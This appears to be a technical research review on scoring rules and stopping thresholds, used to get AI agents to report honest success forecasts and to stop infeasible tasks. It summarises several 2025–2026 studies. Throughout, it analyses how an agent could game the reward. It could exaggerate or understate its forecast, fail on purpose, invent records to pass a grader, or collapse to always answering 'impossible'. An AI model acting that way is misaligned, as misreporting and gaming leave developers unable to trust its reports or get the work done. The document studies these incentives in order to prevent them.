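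These effects are large, but the program was maximising the theorem's own formula, so it was bound to favour confidences above the bar whenever the group contained one. The experiment shows that a model's ordinary answers vary enough for such selection to matter, but it can't show that a model would learn to exaggerate. The "confidence" was also an average of the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, not a probability it stated. When the researchers had the model state its confidence, it gave 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest.

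### When the agent would rather stop

All these results assume that continuing is never worth less to the agent than stopping. That is true when the agent is rewarded only for success, but not when the developer also penalizes steps or rewards honest stops.

Let success pay *L*, continuing cost *c*, and an honest stop pay *s* (no longer the agent's chance of completing a feasible task). An agent with a chance *p* of success expects *L* × *p* − *c* if it continues and *s* if it stops. It prefers to continue when *p* is above

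*q* = (*c* + *s*)/*L*

The agent's stopping threshold is *q*. If the developer also uses *q* as the cut-off, an honest forecast always gets the agent the option it prefers, so it can't gain by crossing the cut-off dishonestly. For example, with *L* = 1, *c* = 0.04 and *s* = 0, the cut-off is 0.04. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.01 but states 0.04 makes an attempt worth 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, when it could have stopped for 0.

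The payoff from the decision is therefore a proper scoring rule. It isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.01 and 0.03 both stop the work and give the same payoff. Adding the Brier score with any positive weight *w* makes the total strictly proper, as long as the developer scores the forecast whether or not the work continues. A dishonest forecast *x* never has a higher expected payoff from the decision than the honest forecast *p*, and it increases the expected Brier penalty by *w* × (*x* − *p*)².

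The cut-off has to be exactly *q*. An honest agent's expected payoff from the decision is *s* when its belief *p* is below the cut-off and *L* × *p* − *c* when it is above. The two are equal only at *q*, so with any other cut-off the payoff jumps. Frongillo and Kash's theorem, which covers decisions like this one as well as ordinary forecasts, requires the honest payoff to be a convex function of the agent's belief, and a convex function can't jump between its endpoints. Adding the Brier score can't remove the jump, because it only adds a smooth curve.

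The table lists the beliefs that an agent would misreport if *L* = *w* = 1, *s* = 0, the task fixes the label, and the agent completes every feasible task.

| Cost of continuing | Cut-off | Beliefs misreported | Best report for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.0015 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | none | the belief itself |
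| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.18 | just below 0.04 |

In the last row, the agent understates its chance of success to avoid work that the developer wants done but the agent considers not worth the resources. This would lead to false stops. Understatement is therefore a problem too, alongside the usual worry that agents will exaggerate in order to keep going.

Boutilier's 2011 analysis also reaches this condition. He proves that an expert who cares about the decision will be honest at every belief if and only if the payment is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The deduction is unnecessary when the decision maker always chooses the option the expert would have chosen, as happens with the cut-off at *q*.

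If the cut-off is in the wrong place, the developer could deduct a fixed amount on each feasible task, equal to what the agent earns there on average. The agent would still gain *L* by succeeding, but would gain nothing on average by getting the work to continue. Deducting everything the agent actually earned by continuing would cancel the success reward and leave the agent no reason to finish the task.

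This requires the developer to know the agent's payoffs. Boutilier shows that if the developer knows each payoff only to within a range of width δ, the agent can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. At a Brier weight of 1, a misreport of size *d* lowers the agent's expected score by *d*², so with δ = 0.01 the stated probability can be off by up to √0.02, or about 0.14, which is large compared with a cut-off of 0.04. However, the incentive to misreport is greatest near the cut-off, where a wrong decision harms the developer least.

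### What can move the right cut-off

The cut-off at *q* is correct when the agent chooses only once between stopping and carrying out the rest of the attempt. In a long task, the cut-off should fall as the work goes on, because fewer steps remain to reduce the payoff. If each step subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, the cut-off should be 0.2 with 20 steps left and 0.04 with four, so a fixed cut-off would be wrong for most of the attempt.

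The agent may also be able to take one small step before deciding whether to continue. Suppose the charge is 0.01 for a lookup that settles whether the task is feasible, and 0.04 for a full attempt. At a belief of 0.03, starting the attempt is worth −0.01, but doing the lookup first is worth 0.03 × 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.019. With a cut-off of 0.04, an honest report would end the work before the lookup, so the agent does better to state 0.04, at a penalty of only 0.0001. The exaggeration also helps the developer, assuming the charges match the real costs. The correct cut-off is 0.01/0.96, or about 0.01.

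If the number is a feasibility estimate, the cut-off also depends on the agent's skill. An agent that completes a fraction *k* of feasible tasks expects *L* × *k* × *f* from continuing, before the cost, so its threshold is (*c* + *s*)/(*L* × *k*). If it completes a third of them, a cost of 0.04 gives a threshold of 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.04, that agent would understate beliefs of 0.05 or 0.10. A success estimate avoids this problem because it already includes the agent's skill.

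The original premise returns if the agent can fool the grading program. The agent that knows six of its eleven records never existed can invent them, which takes no extra steps and has a 2% chance of passing. Continuing is therefore worth 0.02 even though the task is infeasible. If an honest stop earns no reward, the agent maximizes its expected score by stating 0.04 instead of 0, losing 0.0016 on the forecast, and submitting the invented records. A reward above 0.02 for an honest stop removes this incentive. A reward of 0.03 would raise the agent's threshold from 0.04 to 0.07, but the developer could bring it back to 0.04 by cutting the charge for an attempt to 0.01.

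### Forecasts about work that nobody carries out

Ending an attempt also prevents anyone from learning whether it would have succeeded. Economists and computer scientists encountered this problem when studying experts who advise on a choice between options. The decision maker asks how likely each option is to succeed, carries out one, and never learns whether the others would have succeeded.

Suppose an agent sees two ways to fix a bug, one with a 60% chance of working and one with a 10% chance. The developer will pick the approach with the higher stated probability and score only that forecast. If the agent is judged only by the Brier score, honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the agent states 0 for the good approach and 0.1 for the bad one, the developer picks the bad one and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agent therefore scores better by steering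 the developer towards the approach that will probably fail.

Othman and Sandholm found a rule in 2010 that prevents this, according to *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011). If *x* is the stated probability of success, the rule gives a score of 2*x* − *x*² when the chosen option succeeds and −*x*² when it fails. If *p* is the true probability, the expected score is *p*² − (*x* − *p*)², which is 0.36 for an honest report on the good approach and 0.01 on the bad one. Because 2*x* − *x*² equals 1 − (1 − *x*)², the rule is equivalent to a reward of 1 for success minus the Brier score, with equal weights. Damani and colleagues trained a language model on this same combination in 2025.

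Othman and Sandholm also proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecasts fully determine the decision. The agent can state any probability for the rejected approach, as long as it is lower than the one for the chosen approach. This doesn't harm this decision, but it leaves the developer with useless forecasts for the options it didn't take.

In Lovén and colleagues' summary, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2020 that an expert whose report determines the decision can be made to reveal truthfully only the expected value of the option it recommends. If a developer also rewarded accurate forecasts of running time, the agent would have a reason to recommend an approach that always takes an hour over one that works more often. The developer can safely ask for the chance of success because, when success has a fixed value, that chance determines the expected value.

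Chen and Kash extended Othman and Sandholm's work to every decision rule, including random ones, and to more than two outcomes. Their expert cares only about its score. Applied to a fixed cut-off, their theorem implies that a stopped attempt must pay the same whatever number below the cut-off the agent stated. The plain Brier score breaks this condition if stopped attempts go unscored, since stopping then avoids the penalty. One payment for continued attempts that satisfies the theorem is

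(*q* − *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and stopped attempts pay 0. The agent earns the amount by which its number beats a constant forecast of *q*. Taking the average over *y* gives (*p* − *q*)² − (*x* − *p*)². If *p* is above *q*, honesty earns (*p* − *q*)², which is more than stopping. If *p* is below *q*, the agent would have to state at least *q* to continue, so the second square would be at least as large as the first and it couldn't expect more than 0. The success reward can stay in place alongside this payment if its own threshold is also *q*.

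### Learning from attempts that stop early

A rule like this keeps a well-informed agent honest, but an agent that is too pessimistic can't learn that from its results. Suppose an agent states 0.02 for a kind of task that it would complete 40% of the time. The developer ends every such attempt, so the agent earns 0 and never finds out that its forecast is too low. Calibration measured on finished attempts would not reveal the error, so the developer needs another way to get outcomes for this kind of task.

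The most direct way is to score feasibility estimates on tasks already labeled feasible or infeasible, though this requires making and checking the tasks. But the labels don't show whether the agent would have succeeded, so they can't correct an agent that judges feasibility well but underestimates its own skill.

Another way is to let some of the stopped attempts run. Say the developer continues a random 5% of the attempts below the cut-off and multiplies their forecast scores by 20. On average, each forecast then counts once (0.05 × 20 = 1), as if the developer had seen every outcome. Multiplying by 20 is the same as dividing by the probability of the chosen action, as in Chen and Kash's theorem, and it makes strict properness possible again below the cut-off. The correct cut-off doesn't change, because a number below it still gives the agent a 95% chance of the option it prefers. Wang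 and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used strictly proper rules for decisions to train agents in simulations of repeated choices, a much simpler setting than a long coding task.

The extra attempts use few resources, but the scores are very noisy. Among 1,000 stopped attempts with a true 2% chance of success, the developer would run 50 and expect one success. Its forecast penalty would be 20 × 0.98² = 19.2, compared with a success reward of 1. The standard deviation of the score is about 4.5 times what it would be if the developer ran every attempt.

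The large weight also gives an agent forecasting its own success a strong reason to fail on purpose when it has to continue. To prevent this, the developer would have to cut the Brier weight to about 0.05 or give the rest of the attempt to another copy of the agent whose reward doesn't depend on the forecast.

A developer can instead collect forecasts with a separate probe. The developer copies the record of an attempt partway through, asks the agent for a probability based on the copy, and lets the original attempt run to its end. The answer affects only the agent's score, so the usual proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score applies. Every attempt runs in full, so no outcome is missing, but the developer saves no compute on these attempts. If the agent can tell the probe from the question that decides whether work continues, it can also learn to answer the probe honestly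 and exaggerate on the other question.

Lovén and colleagues propose using the forecast of a separate forecaster, which they call a critic, to decide whether work continues. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, so its reward does not favor continuing or stopping. Their proof assumes that the critic has all the information the acting agent has about its chances. Small errors matter more for the decision than for the score. A critic whose numbers are off by 0.02 loses only 0.0004 under the Brier score, but with a cut-off of 0.04 it could make the wrong decision on any task with a true chance of success between 0.02 and 0.06.

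## Whether stated estimates lead to better decisions to stop

A good forecast saves work only if someone acts on it. The agent or the developer may compare it with the wrong threshold, or the forecast probability may drop too late to save much work. The agent may also recognise that a task is blocked and still carry on.

### The developer's threshold

The developer's threshold for stopping has the same form as the agent's, with real costs and benefits in place of rewards. Let *V* be what a finished task is worth to the developer, *C* what the rest of the attempt costs, and *H* what an honest stop is worth. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, continuing with a chance of success *p* is worth *p* × *V* − *C*. That is more than *H* when

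*p* > (*C* + *H*) / *V*

Suppose a finished task is worth $20 and an attempt costs $1 in computing. Stopping honestly is worth $2, because the developer can correct the request right away. The threshold probability for attempting the task is then (1 + 2)/20, or 0.15.

The threshold changes a lot if a failed attempt has some value or causes a loss. Suppose every failed attempt ends with a report as useful as an honest stop. Continuing is then worth *p* × 20 + (1 − *p*) × 2 − 1, which is more than the $2 from stopping when *p* is above 1/18, or about 0.06. Suppose instead that a failing agent makes up a result, and the developer loses $10 before noticing. Continuing is then worth *p* × 20 − (1 − *p*) × 10 − 1, and the threshold rises to 13/30, or about 0.43. A developer therefore has to know how an agent fails, as well as how often, before choosing a threshold.

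The formula also assumes a single choice between stopping and finishing the attempt. Take an agent with a 10% chance of success, which is below 0.15. The first $0.20 of its remaining work is a test that passes one time in five. If the test passes, the chance of success rises to 50%, and if it doesn't, the chance drops to 0. Stopping now is worth $2 and working to the end regardless is worth $1. Running the test and then deciding is worth

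0.2 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.80) + 0.8 × 2 − 0.20 = $3.24

So the agent should run the test. But if the forecast stayed at 10% whatever the test showed, the agent would stop afterwards anyway and the $0.20 would be wasted. Waiting is worth its cost only if later forecasts distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. The search agents' forecasts were close to guessing until their last steps, so they would have gained little by waiting.

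A better Brier score may not help with this decision either, because it gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1 and the developer uses only one. For example, a set of 1,000 tasks might include 200 with a 5% chance of success and 800 with a 90% chance. One agent states 0.05 for the hard tasks and 0.60 for the easy ones, for an expected Brier score of 0.154. Another states 0.20 and 0.90 and gets 0.086, which is better because lower scores are better. At a threshold of 0.15, the first agent makes the right choice on every task, but the second never stops. On each of the 200 hard tasks, the second agent passes up an honest stop worth $2 for an attempt worth 0.05 × 20 − 1 = $0, which costs the developer $400 in all. The second agent also has the better expected log score.

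### Nine contracts

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make choices that fit their own estimates. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one short Python problem. Before accepting or declining an offer, it stated its chance of solving the problem in one try. For each contract it accepted, it earned $1 if its code passed the tests or lost $1 if it didn't, and then learned the result.

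Accepting a contract is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so a model that cares only about average profit should accept when *p* is above 0.5. The researchers drew the problems from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine problems, each either solvable or unsolvable, so exactly half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting everything or nothing would therefore earn $0 on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. "Unsolvable" meant only that these models had failed, so the stated probabilities were estimates of success.

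Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near 0. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it had cut its acceptance rate to about the ideal 50%, and its profit rose. GPT-4.5 and other Sonnet models also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

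Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to accepting fewer contracts, because the models' AUROC improved only slightly, if at all. Accepting fewer at random would have earned nothing, because a model's average profit is (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is the share of solvable contracts it accepts and *b* is the share of unsolvable ones. For example, accepting 95% and 85% earns 5 cents per contract, while accepting 70% and 30% earns 20 cents. The successful models could already partly distinguish solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, and they earned more by moving their cut-off to make better use of that ability.

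The paper's other main finding is that all the models chose roughly rationally, given their estimates. The researchers grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far and looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. Nearly all decisions were consistent with these cut-offs. That is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The model wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, so it may have adjusted one to fit the other. And if a model accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off of 0 matches 95% of its decisions, whatever its estimates are.

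Barkan and colleagues also worked out a utility function for each model, meaning how much it seems to value each level of profit. At the cut-off *t*, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the utility of a profit of *w* dollars, then *t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*), which rearranges to

*t* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *t*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

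With a cut-off of 0.7, losing a dollar weighs about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. The equation guarantees that utility rises with profit for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so this result, which the paper treats as a sign of rationality, couldn't have come out otherwise. The finding that every model was risk averse, which in this equation means a cut-off above 0.5, is more informative. The models required better than even odds by their own estimates, and this made up for some of their overconfidence.

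That complicates training. If a proper scoring rule lowered a model's estimates but its cut-off stayed high, the model might start declining work it should accept. Nobody has tested whether the cut-off would adjust. The experiment also made the choice unusually clear. The model was told the stakes, instructed to decline when unsure, and asked to decide before starting any work. A coding agent at step 36 usually isn't given such an explicit choice.

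### Stopping on "impossible"

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, studied decisions made during the work. They recorded complete runs by five models without enforcing a budget. They then replayed each run, pausing at every turn except the last (or at a sample of turns in the long coding runs), and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish within a set budget. The model could give a range, such as 400 to 600 tokens, or answer "impossible". Each model had 448 runs: 128 Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes onto targets), 128 search questions, 128 simulations of a warehouse business and 64 coding tasks from SWE-bench.

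An answer of "impossible" counted as correct if that run failed to finish within its budget, so it was a judgment about the current attempt, not about whether anyone could do the task. The model declared the task impossible instead of stating a probability. It chose its own threshold for doing so, and no scoring rule rewarded it for using the developer's threshold.

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the developer had ended each run at the first "impossible":

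| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The paper calls this a low risk, but whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 attempts cost $1 each and half would fail. A rule that saves 64% of the tokens on the failures would save $32 of computing. If it also lowered the success rate by the full 4.2 points, it would lose 4.2 successes, which at $20 each is $84. If each correct stop is also worth $2 and the rule makes 29 of them, as GPT-5.2 Instant's rate would imply, the total gain is $90. That is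 only $6 more than the loss, and nearly two thirds of the gain comes from the correct stops.

Lin and colleagues also report that the warnings came late. On failed runs, the models still predicted success in more than 70% of checks after 60% of the budget was gone, and this share fell sharply only in the final 20%. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's warnings would have stopped 56% of its failed runs and saved 56% of the tokens in all its failed runs. If the stopped runs were of average length, the warnings must have come near the start of those runs, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that they came late.

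Two features of the experiment may explain part of this. First, the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model predicts success again a turn later, so it can stop a run long before the average forecast turns pessimistic. Second, the savings came mostly from the coding and warehouse runs. The researchers set the warehouse cash target and spending limits after each run so that half of the runs would miss them, and some of those targets may have looked out of reach from the start. The rule saved almost nothing on the search questions, where most models' runs lasted only two to four turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't correctly flag any failing searches.

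The experiment tested the stopping rule on replayed runs, not live agents. Replay is a fair test of a rule that only ends runs, but the savings exclude the tokens a model would use to estimate its chance of success at every turn.

Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make these estimates for small Sokoban puzzles. The untrained model was right about whether a run would finish within budget in 25.5% of cases. After supervised training on 794 examples with correct answers, it was right in about 90%. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning without supervised training first, it either answered "impossible" every time or produced answers in an invalid format.

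The reward explains the first kind of collapse, because the untrained model could earn more by always answering "impossible" than by always giving a range. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and half of the training cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" earned 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on average. A range that contained the true remaining cost earned up to 1.8, with less for wider ranges. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost only 10.5% of the time, so always giving a range would have earned at most 0.5 × 0.105 × 1.8, or about 0.094, on average.

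The Brier score doesn't have this problem. On the same balanced cases, the average penalty would be 0.5 for always stating 0 and 0.25 for always stating 0.5. Training would therefore tend to push a model that couldn't yet distinguish the cases towards 0.5 instead of 0. The model could still produce invalid answers, so supervised training on the format might be useful either way.

Most of what the models learned was specific to the setting. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on Sokoban and tested it on search questions, or the reverse, it kept between 17% and 36% of its reward and judged between 41% and 50% of the new cases correctly.

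### Recognising a blocker and carrying on

An agent that has already found the blocker can still fail to stop, so forecasting isn't its difficulty. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 64 infeasible or underspecified command-line tasks adapted from Terminal-Bench. It identified the true blocker in 54 of the tasks (84.4%) but stopped correctly in only 26 (40.6%).

Not all of the 28 tasks in between were cases where the agent identified the blocker and kept working anyway. To count as a correct stop, the agent had to identify the blocker, make nothing up, formally abandon the task by writing a file itself, and give the right reason. An agent that stopped but gave a reason the checker didn't accept therefore also fell into the gap. The size of the gap also varies. In the starting configuration of a separate experiment on the same 64 tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in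 about 67% and stopped correctly in 45%, a gap of 22 percentage points instead of 44.

Chen and colleagues tried to close the gap without training the model by changing its harness, the program around the model that holds its prompts, checks and stopping rules. In each of eight rounds, another instance of GPT-5.5 proposed three changes, and the researchers kept whichever version scored best. One of the two searches scored versions only on correct stops on blocked tasks, while the other also counted completed feasible tasks. On the Terminal-Bench tasks used for the search, the first raised correct stops from 45.3% to 93.8%. The second raised them from 53.1% to 76.6%, and completed feasible tasks from 55.8% to 72.1%.

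Very little of this improvement carried over to new tasks in the simulated shop, the only setting where they measured stops on new blocked tasks. They also asked for a feasibility estimate on each of these tasks in a separate session:

| Harness | AUROC | Brier score | Correct stops, 32 blocked tasks | Completed, 32 feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.63 | 0.32 | 8 | 19 |
| Chosen for correct stops | 0.86 | 0.23 | 8 | 9 |
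| Chosen for stops and completed tasks | 0.83 | 0.23 | 10 | 19 |

The initial agent's forecasts were worse than stating 0.5 every time, which would have scored 0.25. Both searches made the forecasts much better at separating feasible from blocked tasks, but the number of correct stops hardly changed. The two chosen versions forecast about equally well, but one completed 28.1% of the feasible tasks and the other 59.4%. With one run per task, a difference of two correct stops is not meaningful, but a difference of ten completed tasks is probably real.

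This result is the most direct evidence that better forecasts needn't lead to better decisions to stop. But the agent gave its forecast in a separate session, and the forecast had no influence on the work. The result therefore can't show that an agent would ignore an estimate it had just written down in the middle of a task, or that a developer couldn't have used the estimates to stop the agent.

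An agent can also fail a feasible task without giving up on it, so false stops need not explain all of the lower completion rate. On 45 new feasible tasks from Terminal-Bench, over three runs, the version chosen only for correct stops completed 55.6% and falsely stopped on 4.4%. The version chosen for both aims completed 63.7% and falsely stopped on 0.7%. False stops can account for at most 3.7 of the 8.1 percentage points by which the completion rates differ. The rest must come from other changes the first search made to the harness.

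The agents did worst on blockers that appear only during the work, such as an order that turns out to belong to another customer. An estimate updated at every step should be most useful for these blockers. Among the tasks used in the search, the version chosen for both aims stopped correctly on only 44% of tasks with late blockers in Terminal-Bench and 24% in the shop, even when stops counted as correct regardless of the reason given. It stopped correctly on at least 65% of tasks whose blockers were visible earlier. On 11 new shop tasks with late blockers, none of the three versions ever stopped correctly.

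A developer could ask the agent to think again before it finishes. When Chen and colleagues did this once in each shop task, in neutral words, the agent corrected 58% of its wrong feasibility judgments and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. On Terminal-Bench, the same question corrected none of the runs that had failed to stop. About 13% of the runs that had stopped no longer counted as correct afterwards, although the scoring was stricter after the question.

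### Stopping without a stated number

The harness can decide to stop instead of the agent. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the harness could write the stop file itself, based on the state of the environment, and it did so for 53 of the 64 blocked tasks. They gave no credit for these stops because the agent hadn't made the decision. That might not matter to a developer who only wants the work to end. But the test contained no feasible tasks, so it doesn't measure how often such a harness would stop feasible tasks by mistake.

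Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. They trained a simple classifier for each of the first six rounds of an attempt, using the activations at the last word fragment of the agent's action. The attempt ends if the predicted risk of failure exceeds a cut-off in any round. They tested this in July 2026 on three small models in WebShop and in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, with 800 attempts for each model in each environment.

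In TextCraft, the classifier for Qwen-2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, it reached only 0.59 after the first round but 0.90 by the third. These are high for such an early stage, when stated confidence in other experiments was often close to useless. But the tasks are simpler than those other researchers used to test stated confidence, and the models were never asked for a probability. The results therefore don't show whether activations would outperform a stated estimate on the same attempts, let alone an estimate trained with a proper scoring rule.

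Ruan and colleagues did compare a rule based on the model's activations with one based on visible behaviour. The behaviour rule used the number of rounds with error messages, the length of the record and of the latest output, and the probability the model assigned to its own words. When each rule had to let 95% of successful attempts finish, the activation rule saved 42% of all tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, and the behaviour rule saved 10%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, they saved 42% and 25%. Adding the behavioural signals to the activations didn't help.

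Using a different cut-off in each round mattered too. In the full system, which combined both kinds of signal, the savings were:

| Model and environment | 90% of successes kept | 95% of successes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TextCraft | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TextCraft | 47% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TextCraft | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WebShop | 36% | 21% |
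| Llama-3.2-3B, WebShop | 25% | 14% |

A single check at the best round saved between 3% and 40% of all tokens while keeping 90% of successes. That total includes tokens used in successful attempts, so these percentages aren't comparable with Lin and colleagues' figures, which are shares of the tokens in failed runs.

Repeated checks add up in a way that a developer who uses stated probabilities must also allow for. If two checks each let 98% of successful attempts through, the pair lets 98% through when both would stop the same attempts. It lets only 96% through when they would stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore measure the share of successes that survive every check, and they offer a test on fresh attempts before the system goes into use. If the true share were only *g*, the chance that all of *n* successful attempts would survive is *g* to the power *n*. To rule this out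 with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *g*

To promise that the system will let 95% of successful attempts finish, the developer needs at least 59 successful attempts, none of which the system would stop. Promising 99% requires at least 299. On difficult tasks with few successes, collecting that many could use more resources than stopping early saves.

A developer could choose the cut-off for a stated probability in the same way, from records of past attempts. Only the forecasts' discrimination would then matter, which weakens the case for a proper scoring rule wherever there are plenty of recorded outcomes. A calibrated probability would still have the advantage of being directly comparable with a threshold such as 0.15. Choosing a cut-off to keep 90% of successes also ignores what those successes are worth. If 100 attempts cost $1 each and half would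 succeed, such a cut-off loses five successes. Saving 60% of the tokens, or $60, is then worthwhile only if a finished task is worth less than $12.

An activation-based rule also ends an attempt without explaining why. The developer saves the remaining computing but gets no report that six of the eleven records never existed, and so loses the $2 that made an honest stop worthwhile in the example. A feasibility estimate could show the developer whether to change the request or try a stronger model, but the classifier can't, because it predicts only whether this agent will fail.

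### The missing experiment

To answer the central question directly, researchers would train an agent with a proper scoring rule on a mixture of feasible and infeasible tasks and then count its honest and false stops on new ones. No published study seems to have done this by October 2026. The nearest ones each lack a different part:

| Study | Training of the model | Tasks | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
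| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | Brier score with an added term | Feasible only, for the live ALFWorld agent | Forecasts and success rates |
| Peng and colleagues | Fixed rewards for a declaration | Solvable and unsolvable puzzles and mathematics | Declarations on test problems |
| Lin and colleagues | Fixed rewards for a declaration or a range | Runs that did or didn't finish within budget | Estimates on replayed runs |
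| Chen and colleagues | None | Feasible and blocked | Actual stops, some on new tasks |

Among the studies that train agents, the first comes closest to testing whether stated estimates lead to better decisions to stop. But its live ALFWorld agent trained on 45 tasks that the researcher picked because attempts at them had mixed results, so it never practised on a task it should have reported as impossible. The agent's forecasts also did not affect whether it continued.

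A convincing experiment would need a control agent that trains on the same infeasible tasks without a forecast score. Practice on infeasible tasks might help an agent recognise them under any reward, so in a comparison with an agent trained only on feasible tasks, the effect of the new data could be mistaken for an effect of the scoring rule. The experiment would also need blockers that appear partway through the work, since every version of the agent failed on those in Chen and colleagues' new shop tasks. Each trained agent should be run twice, once deciding for itself when to stop and once with the developer applying a threshold to its forecasts. If the agent stopped at the right time only in the second run, the training would have taught it to forecast but not to act on the forecast.
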